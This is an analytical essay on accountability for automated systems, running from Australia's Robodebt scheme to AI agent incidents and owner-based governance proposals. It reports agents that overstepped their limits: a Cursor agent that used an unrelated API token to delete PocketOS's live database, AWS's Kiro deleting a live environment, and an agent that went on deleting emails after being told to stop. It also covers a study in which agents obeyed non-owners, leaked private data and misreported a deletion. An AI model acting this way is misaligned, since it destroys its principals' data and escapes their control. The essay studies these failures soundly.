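DSS wanted to keep assessing income fortnightly and was counting on a new payroll reporting system to supply exact fortnightly earnings, so a move to annual figures conflicted with its plans. However, it had no backlog to clear, and its officials considered the proposal slowly.

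Ministers wanted savings. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and promptly asked DHS for ways to protect the welfare budget, especially against fraud. He told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In the 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

On 22 October 2014 the heads of the two departments signed an agreement that promised to share responsibility for results and access to information. Five days later a DHS manager emailed DSS an analysis of the backlog. His superior, Mark Withnell, objected within minutes that "now we have given away control of it!", and the manager withdrew the email.

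### Legal advice on two sides of a boundary

DSS officials heard about the proposal at meetings in October 2014. One later testified that they had found it laughable, and another said it was so bad it made him want to swear. Neither told DHS. On 7 November a DSS policy adviser wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend such a debt in court. DSS then waited for formal legal advice before passing on his concerns.

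The one-sentence formal advice, which arrived on 18 December, was that a debt calculated by smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to SBS, a former DSS director told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white". But an official who wanted the scheme to go ahead could have read "may not" as meaning that the method might still be lawful. The Christmas shutdown had begun by 18 December, and nobody at DSS told DHS about the advice.

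In July 2014 one of DHS's own lawyers, worried about accuracy, suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure. Jason Ryman, the director developing the proposal, thought this would "defeat the purpose". In January 2015 Ryman asked the lawyers three questions about online notices and about applying the data automatically when someone did not reply. They answered only those questions, so their advice did not cover whether averaging was lawful. A December 2014 draft of the proposal had already stated that it needed no legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any DHS lawyer had seen that draft.

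DSS finally put its objection in writing on 20 January 2015, telling Withnell and a colleague that its lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with the law. Unlike at Hixon, both halves of the problem had reached one person. The record of the next three days shows DHS officials working around the legal advice.

On 21 January Ryman drafted a reply saying that averaging was consistent with existing debt policy, and asked two of his staff, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One, Tenille Collins, replied that she didn't think so. The other, Michelle Poel, checked with the officials responsible for debt policy, who told her it was a question for those responsible for the means test.

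The next day Andrew Whitecross of DSS told Withnell by phone that averaging could identify cases worth investigating but could not by itself prove a debt. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this but said that DHS lacked the staff to collect the missing information and could not achieve the $1.2 billion if it left out the doubtful cases. After the call, Whitecross expected to hear no more about the proposal.

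At 3.38 that afternoon Poel sent Ryman a draft question for the DHS lawyers, asking whether they knew of any obstacle to using averaged income this way. Twelve minutes later he told her to hold it, because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they had. At 4.27 Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the proposal that no longer mentioned smoothing or a change in the law.

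DSS drafted comments to put the warning back, including a statement that the proposal fundamentally changed how the system assessed income. Golightly asked why DSS could not just say that the proposal needed legislation. DSS then cut its comments to little more than that point.

### How averaging disappeared from the proposal

The brief Morrison received in February still included DSS's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. On 20 February he agreed that the departments should develop the scheme and work on the necessary changes to policy and law. By 3 March, the version of the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from Morrison's portfolio.

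The two inquiries disagree about what DSS officials believed by this time. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed DHS had dropped averaging, because the proposal still covered 866,857 cases and promised $1.1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had told two DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, intending to mislead them. It accepted that similar assurances from DHS had persuaded Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary in charge of social security.

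Whitecross had heard from Withnell that the savings depended on the doubtful cases, so the unchanged figures are strong evidence that DSS could have discovered the truth, but weaker evidence that it did. The later inquiry also had the advantage of questioning the officials again with this point in mind. Even on that inquiry's more generous account, Wilson failed to make sure her staff were satisfied about the law, and then failed to check what DHS built.

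The remedy depends on which account is right. If DSS was deceived, it needed a way to inspect the software for itself. If its officials knew, they needed the power to stop the scheme and a reason to use it. In both accounts, each department could treat lawfulness as the other's responsibility. DHS could say that DSS was responsible for the law and had stopped objecting, while DSS could say that DHS ran the scheme and had promised not to average income.

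Morrison, the minister responsible for the law, had read a warning about it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he reasonably relied on the later paperwork, given how many proposals he had to handle in six weeks. Like the commander in the Black Hawk case, he was too far from the work to notice a gap in what his subordinates gave him.

### The checks that DHS removed

DHS ran pilots in 2015 and launched the full online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

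Officers previously had to look for evidence of a debt, but now the person who received the letter had to show that there was none, sometimes for work done five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some people had moved house and never got the letter. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it.

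The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have predicted that the software would use averaging in most cases. By 27 January 2017, the software had used averaging for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, which made it very hard for anyone to find the error.

The officer's call to an employer was slow and expensive, but it was how DHS checked whether a discrepancy was a debt. After DHS removed that step, the software had no way to detect that a person had been out of work.

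### Warnings from staff, tribunals and the courts

Some of the people building the scheme had doubts about it. Collins saw no exposure in January 2015, but she had been uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers, policy staff or outside groups, according to Macdonald (2023) in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Ryman shared Collins's reservations but felt pressed for time.

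By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and Australia's main council of welfare organizations wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. On 10 January 2017 a DHS lawyer named Gladman told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside legal advice (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023)), but the scheme continued for nearly three more years.

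People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In some cases its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS then collected better evidence for the person who had appealed, but went on averaging everyone else's income. The departments had agreed that DHS would refer decisions on significant legal points to DSS, but DSS took little interest in these cases until DHS referred one in mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily see the pattern in its rulings.

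The 2018 case led to a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz, which said in August that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finish it. In March 2019, government lawyers gave DHS similar advice about a woman who had taken her debt to the Federal Court. DHS recalculated her debt from her actual income instead of defending averaging before a judge, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported, so the court never ruled on the method in her case.

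In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. DHS did not show this advice to DSS for six weeks, according to Lawyers Weekly. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared in a second case that averaging was not enough.

### The Ombudsman's first inquiry

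The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had the best chance to stop the scheme early. He began an inquiry in January 2017 and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS had just obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which said averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or court decision. DSS gave the Ombudsman this opinion but not the one from 2014.

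When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS officials handed over the 2014 opinion. They said DHS had since removed the legal problem by changing the process to let people correct the tax data, but the proposal had included this from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". DHS staff had contributed a good deal to the report. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

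The Ombudsman was independent, and he did better than QinetiQ had on the Nimrod because he asked the right question and obtained the right document. But he relied on the departments he was investigating to tell him what it meant. He could have questioned the contradiction between the two opinions, since the Royal Commission thought DSS's explanation made no sense even on its own terms. His approval also left the scheme better protected than if he had never looked at it.

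### Refunds, settlements and findings on individuals

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which probably includes people who had not yet paid anything.

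The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. News reports at the time valued the settlement at $1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only $112 million was new compensation. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission revealed evidence of what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle the appeal, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

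Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The commission at first declined to investigate, then reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Morrison, the former DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell, DHS's chief lawyer Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert of DSS. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because the main admissions it had obtained could not be used in a criminal court.

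The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* describes a separate inquiry into officials' conduct, which considered the evidence independently. In 2024 the inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the two departments' agreement require them to share legal advice wherever their work overlaps. This would have helped in November and December 2014, when DSS did not disclose its doubts, but less after 20 January 2015, because by then DHS knew what the DSS lawyers thought. The government has since implemented another recommendation, which requires any advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation to accompany the proposal to Cabinet. Under that rule, Withnell could not have removed the warning by rewriting an attachment.

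### How far the case applies to AI agents

Robodebt's software followed fixed rules that officials had chosen in meetings and emails, so it was not an AI agent. The case is good evidence about what happens when one department automates work that depends on another department's rules, though not about what happens when software chooses its own steps. The Department of Human Services (DHS) did not need anyone at the Department of Social Services (DSS) to approve each debt, and the software could repeat one legal mistake thousands of times a week while complaints arrived individually.

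An agent could make such a mistake harder to find. DSS could object to averaging in advance because DHS had to describe it in a proposal. If an agent were told to resolve the backlog and found a payslip missing, it might start averaging on its own, much as the retailer's agent turned to store credit, and DSS would have no proposal to read. The agent might also handle cases differently, averaging one person's income, emailing another's employer and accepting a third person's word. The court's 2019 declaration undermined every debt based on averaging alone because the software had treated people alike. With an agent, someone would first have to work out how it had handled each case.

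Agents might also reduce the pressure that led to averaging. DHS said it did not have enough staff to collect fortnightly figures, and software that can write to employers and read payslips could do much of that work if instructed to. But if DHS judged the agent by the money it recovered, that measure would still discourage waiting for an employer's reply.

The case is less useful as a guide to honest mistakes because some officials deceived others. Sharing documents does little good when one side rewrites them. DSS would have been safer if it had regularly recalculated a sample of debts from the live system fortnight by fortnight, which would have exposed the income averaging regardless of what Withnell said. Australia now requires government uses of AI to have accountable owners, but an owner inside DHS would have had the same savings target as Withnell.

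## AI agent incidents at Meta, Amazon and PocketOS

Unlike Robodebt's software, the agents that companies now use choose their own steps. Three incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 show some of the ways this can go wrong. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, an agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a live system. At Meta, an agent posted advice that led an employee to expose private data. At PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for car rental businesses, an agent deleted the database that held its customers' bookings.

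For each incident, it helps to ask who set the task, whose permissions the agent used, whose data or service was harmed, and who could have stopped it. The answers are less certain than those for Hixon or General Motors, because they come from leaked documents, unnamed employees, company statements and one founder's account.

### Meta, March 2026

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. The employee who asked the question acted on the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see.

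Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The agent's post was labeled as AI-generated, and Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

The agent's only unapproved action was to post a reply, which did not itself expose the data. The exposure came after a person acted on that reply, presumably using their own access to Meta's systems. Tighter limits on what the agent could do to those systems would therefore not have prevented the exposure.

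The engineer who set the task could have stopped the post but had no chance to read it first. The employee who followed the advice could have asked someone to check it but may have assumed that the engineer already had, although the label was a reason for doubt. The people responsible for the exposed data could have required their own approval before anyone widened access to it. According to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident more severe, so a better-behaved agent might have removed only part of the danger.

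There is little other public evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists only one news report, which drew on an article in The Information. Summaries of that article do not specify what the advice was or which departments were involved, so retellings that include these details may be unreliable.

### AWS, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings that the system ran on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes what four people told the Financial Times. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

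Amazon denies that AI was to blame and attributes the incident to user error. It says a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) gave the engineer broader access than expected. According to Amazon, the same fault could have let any other developer tool, or a person typing commands, do the same damage. By default, Kiro requests authorization before it acts, and users configure which actions it may take. The company told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

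Amazon also says the effects were very small. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. It was limited to one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The Financial Times reported that AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and given them the same permissions. The agent's change did not require approval, although a second person would normally have had to approve it. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

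Amazon's account and the employees' account can both be true. Amazon says the engineer's permissions were too broad, and the employees say nobody else had to approve the agent's use of them. Amazon's main safeguard after the incident was mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. This supports the employees' claim that no second approval had been required.

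Amazon has good reason to say that the faulty role was dangerous with or without Kiro. Its claim that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence is weaker, because an engineer with too much access still has to decide to delete a live system, and most would hesitate or ask a colleague. The engineers set the task and supplied the permissions. The second engineer, whose approval AWS would normally have required, was best placed to stop the deletion.

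Employees also described a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though GeekWire notes that the newspaper reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. The event may have involved only an internal system, and too few facts are public to draw conclusions from it.

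### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave a routine task to a coding agent from the company Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described the incident in a post on X and in an interview with IBM's Aquino (2026) for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do so, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets software send commands to another company's service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task, and that token allowed every kind of command, including deletion.

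The test volume and the live volume had the same name, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The agent's command deleted the live database and its backup in nine seconds. Crane was watching, but he did not realize what had happened until texts began to arrive about systems going down. His customers lost reservation records and new sign-ups, and 30 hours later he was still working to restore the service.

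Crane is the only source for most of this, and his account puts much of the responsibility on his suppliers. He says he was using the best model available, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, as vendors advise. But somebody had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. The agent could fail to follow the safety rules, but without the token it could not have deleted anything at Railway.

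Of the people in these three incidents, Crane comes closest to being a single owner. He ran the company, set the task, watched the agent work and answered to the customers afterwards. He had every reason to stop the agent but only nine seconds to do it. An owner in his position can do much more before the agent starts, by checking which tokens it can reach and keeping a backup somewhere else. Railway could also have stopped the deletion by requiring confirmation, but it was a different company and had no part in setting the task.

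### What Amazon changed, and what it later said about human review

AWS's requirement for peer review is undisputed, but the rules in Amazon's retail business are harder to establish. In early March 2026 the shopping site failed for nearly six hours, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a meeting about a series of outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, his briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

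Amazon told Fortune (2026) that those engineers do not need such approval. In a public statement, Amazon said reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It added that only one of the recent incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

Other leaked documents suggest how both sides could be right. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, under which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that rule covered all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer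 had used AI, then Amazon tightened its approvals and its denial was still literally true. This is the most likely reading, but it depends on documents that only journalists have seen.

Amazon connects only one of its retail incidents with an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. As at Meta, the agent's error reached the live system through a person who acted on its advice.

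By June 2026 Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, was arguing publicly against relying on human approval. He told The Register that "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. That person remains responsible for the result even if nobody approved the individual steps. This approach relies on narrow permissions and automatic limits to stop the agent.

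A separate identity for the agent would correct one of the faults that employees described in December, when AWS's tools had the engineer's own permissions. However, logging an agent's actions under its own identity does not prevent a deletion. That still depends on someone setting the permissions correctly, which did not happen with the AWS role.

Brandwine also described agents that become stuck on one destructive plan, such as deleting and recreating a database when the task was to upgrade it. He said explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked better than just forbidding it. His example closely resembles what employees said Kiro had done. The resemblance does not prove that AI caused the December interruption, but it makes coincidence a less plausible explanation.

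Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents in large numbers, and that waiting for human approval slows them down. Brandwine could still be right, and his argument is narrower than the headline suggests. A colleague who reviews one change to a live system has a very different job from someone who approves agents' actions all day, so AWS could accept his argument and still keep the peer review it introduced after December.

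### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

In all three incidents, the agent was working for the person who had set its task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other people give the instructions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a group chat, with no restrictions on which tools it could use.

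Every agent in the study had an owner, who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else was a "non-owner." Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. Two of them ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it sent him the text of nine emails between other people.

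Rewording a request could get past a refusal. One agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when he asked for the full email, it sent the whole thing, including the number and bank account and medical details. Another refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in its refusal.

Ash also damaged its owner's property on a non-owner's instructions. A researcher asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email account. The researcher approved this twice. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message remained on the email provider's server. Its owner had to reinstall the email software. Like the retailer's refund agent, Ash could not complete the task directly, so it used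 another method available to it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures were possible, not how common they were. They gave early software very wide access and encouraged people to attack it. A company with tighter permissions and a newer model might have far fewer problems. The study is still good evidence that giving someone the title and powers of owner does not stop an agent from taking orders from everybody else.

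An agent that obeyed only its owner would be safer but of little use across departments. The retailer's refund agent has to respond to customers, and finance or the fraud team may also have good reasons to instruct it. Someone therefore has to decide what each group may ask for and build those limits into the agent's permissions. The agents in the study tended to judge a request by whether it looked suspicious, and a request for a list of emails looks ordinary.

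### Two papers that apply accident research to AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its central concept from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* accident. Normalization of deviance occurs when people repeatedly breach a safety norm without a disaster and come to regard the breach as normal. Unlike Snook's practical drift, which concerns units whose habits grow apart, it can happen within a single team.

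The paper traces four causes through the *Challenger* launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The causes are pressure to deliver, the belief that past success proves safety, structural secrecy, and regulators who have grown too close to the companies they regulate. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are now present in AI laboratories.

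They acknowledge that this proves little, writing that "consistency is not proof." They chose the three disasters for their thorough records, which leaves Perrow's objection about selection unanswered. When safety researchers resign from a laboratory or it rewrites its safety policy, the cause may be normalization, or the laboratory may be learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether an organization is learning or normalizing deviance. Its rules should change in response to new safety information if it is learning, and in response to competitors if it is normalizing deviance. They proposed this test for AI laboratories, but it also suits companies that use agents. The peer review at AWS and the extra reviews in Amazon's store both followed outages, which looks like learning. Brandwine's argument is harder to classify, because he has evidence that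 reviewers tire, but his employer would also profit if its customers needed fewer reviewers.

At Amazon, pressure to use AI is easier to document than normalization. In an October 2026 memo to the company's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledges that Amazon had sometimes measured adoption of AI tools, or the amount of text that engineers processed with them. Terkowitz calls such measures deeply flawed and warns of harm if managers turn them into targets. An engineer with such a target has a reason to give work to an agent even when the agent doesn't suit it. No evidence connects these measures to the December interruption.

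Brandwine also uses the term normalization of deviance, but seems to draw the opposite lesson from it. He thinks discipline slips at the approval step, as it does when hospital staff stop responding to false alarms. Barkett and colleagues want a safety office that can delay or halt a release and that managers under pressure to ship could not overrule. The two proposals are compatible, since such an office could decide whether to deploy an agent and with what permissions, and leave its individual actions to automatic limits.

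*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, builds on Nancy Leveson's approach to safety and argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including managers, incentives and review procedures as well as the model. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. One of the paper's examples is an American healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using past spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias.

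With this approach, it matters less whether AI or a user caused the AWS interruption. PocketOS could lose its database without a malfunction because the token gave its intended access and Railway's system carried out a valid command. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have revealed that two volumes had the same name.

The breadth of the argument is also its main weakness. Kroll and colleagues count culture and political and economic forces as parts of an AI system, so almost any failure will fit their description, and a manager with a limited budget learns little about what to fix first. Their practical recommendations are more specific: senior posts dedicated to safety, records that trace who was responsible for each requirement, and incentives for habitual critics. They base these on earlier disasters and have not tested them at companies that use AI agents.

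### How much had built up beforehand

Each incident depended on a latent condition, such as the faulty role at AWS or the token at PocketOS. Turner's incubation period also requires a build-up of warnings that people missed or misread.

At Amazon's retail business, an early version of the document for the March meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, according to Roytburg's summary of the Financial Times report. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. If the early version was right, evidence against the company's beliefs had been building for months. Amazon maintains that the outages it reviewed were unrelated, in which case whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake.

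In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting them without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. A few weeks later, Meta's in-house agent posted its advice without approval. The first incident was a warning of sorts, though the connection may be obvious only in hindsight. The two incidents involved different agents doing different jobs, and there is no sign that anyone at Meta had dismissed Yue's experience.

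Much of Turner's pattern is missing from these incidents. No outsider is known to have written a letter like the one the haulier sent before Hixon, and there is no evidence that two departments each held half of the facts. No published account describes departments with conflicting objectives pulling an agent in different directions. The damage also took between nine seconds and 13 hours, and people noticed it quickly.

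Some of this may be missing only because nobody has looked for it. Reconstructing who had known what at Hixon took a public inquiry. A reporter with a leaked incident report learns what broke and for how long, but seldom what another department had said about the problem months earlier.

These incidents also became news because something visibly broke. That selection bias matters more for agents that do office work, because their mistakes can be harder to see. In Aquino's article, James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, describes an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, works out whether an employee qualifies, suggests a plan and submits the request. He says it has to be clear whether HR, IT, compliance or the process owner is responsible for what it does. If such an agent misread the eligibility rule, employees would get a confident wrong answer, and most would have no reason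 to question it.

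## One named owner: the proposals, and the record of named responsibility in British banking

Naming a single owner is the simplest way to settle who is responsible for an agent like the one that handles parental leave. One person answers for everything the agent does, and the other departments know who that is.

Departments with conflicting objectives need somebody to decide between them. At the online retailer, customer service wants a complaint settled and the fraud team wants the account frozen. If nobody decides whether store credit is allowed on a frozen account, the agent defaults to its existing permissions, which reflect whatever customer service asked for months earlier. An owner would have to decide once, and her decision would apply to every frozen account the agent handled.

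An owner also gives people someone to call. The refund agent finished its work in under a minute, so the owner will rarely stop the first mistake, but she may well stop the hundredth before a committee could arrange to meet.

A sole owner also can't pass the question to someone else, as staff did at GM and both departments did in Robodebt. Blaming the agent serves little purpose because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter software.

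### What the current proposals ask for

In their August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should answer for each agent, just as company leaders answer for their teams. That party would be responsible for the agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that limit it. Responsibility for the process matters most when work crosses departments, because someone who answers for refunds as a whole can't dismiss the fraud hold as another team's concern.

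One proposal is to give every agent a lasting ID and link it to a named owner, who oversees the agent's setup and behavior. Without this link, a company can identify the agent at fault and still not find the person responsible. The agent may use an account that several people share, or serve many people without recording whose task it was doing. The retailer's agent could easily have the second problem because it works for four departments.

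The study also advises companies to assign responsibility in advance, to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions, because an investigator may later find only reasonable steps and no decisive mistake. Reid and colleagues offer these measures as options for each company to choose from according to the harm its agents could do.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues list it among the reputable guides to running single agents, and cite it to support their advice that an agent should have its own identity in a company's access system instead of borrowing an employee's login. Australia's policy requires accountable owners for government uses of AI, such as processing refunds, whereas an agent's ID links an owner to a piece of software. The two owners can be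 different people when several agents share one job, or when one agent does several.

People who manage AI in large companies also seem to want agents to have owners. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. The practitioners feared that agents would keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Nearly all of them wanted an inventory of agents, showing who owns each one and whether it is active. Elsayed and Jones also propose an "agent card" for each agent, listing its owner, its developer, the tools it connects to and evidence that it has no more access than it needs.

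Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding that companies need inventories. Their interviews still show why naming an owner is not enough. Agents often run with the permissions of the employee who created them. One healthcare practitioner explained that a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent and, by sharing it, give other people access to the same records. The creator might be listed as the agent's owner without realizing this had happened.

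These proposals have had little testing on work that crosses departments. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any organization deliberately connect agents across several business functions through formal protocols.

### When a department counts as an organization

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, which also show how far an owner's authority can reach. Under singular governance, it covers every agent in the system. Under federated governance, where organizations agree on common rules, it covers only the organization's own agents. In open environments, the organization also has to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy until it can verify them.

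Most companies would put their internal agents in the first tier. But for the second tier, Reid and colleagues widen "organisation" to mean any unit of governing authority, which can be a division or even a team. Their reason is that units within one business can also have separate jurisdictions and divergent interests. One of their examples is an office agent that works within a single team but may have to deal with agents elsewhere in the company.

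If the retailer works as one unit, the named owner can change the refund agent's permissions and expect every department to cooperate. If fraud and customer service behave like two organizations, an owner in one of them controls only that department's part of the work, and the two departments first need an agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest that such an agreement set out how to settle disputes and define shared terms, because a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to each side. The retailer had this problem with "payment", which did not include store credit on the fraud team's screen.

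The study mainly covers agents that deal with one another, while the refund agent works alone. But the limit on the owner's authority comes from the departments, so it applies however many agents are involved. A chief executive could try to remove the limit by declaring one person responsible for the whole process. The law has imposed a similar arrangement on British banks since 2016.

### The Senior Managers Regime

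After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and covered insurers by the end of 2018. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave.

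The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime assigns responsibility. The most senior decision-makers hold defined functions, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee, and the regulators approve each person in advance. Firms must also assign each of a list of prescribed responsibilities, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named person. An executive who runs part of the business but holds none of the specific functions takes a catch-all function called "other overall responsibility".

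Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she answers for. The firm also draws up a map of its management and governance arrangements. A reader can compare the statements to look for responsibilities that two people claim or that nobody claims.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control and make sure it follows the rules, but they are not liable for everything that goes wrong in it. In judging those steps, the PRA may consider how large and complex the firm is, and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. This duty is milder than that of military duty holders, who must stop routine flying unless they can show that the risk is acceptable.

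The regime also lets a colleague take over for up to 12 weeks, without the regulators' approval, if a senior manager is unexpectedly away. Any company with an agent running overnight would have to arrange cover for the agent's named owner too.

### What the regulator found in 2020

To evaluate the regime, the PRA examined its own data, questioned its supervisors, interviewed practitioners and surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms, of which about 120 answered. Among those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Around 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Some firms reported better handovers between senior staff, which matters because an owner who leaves can take knowledge of the job with them.

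Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions involved, though a balanced sample of that size can still be informative. The greater weakness is that the PRA was asking the firms it regulates whether its own rules worked, and it urged caution for this reason.

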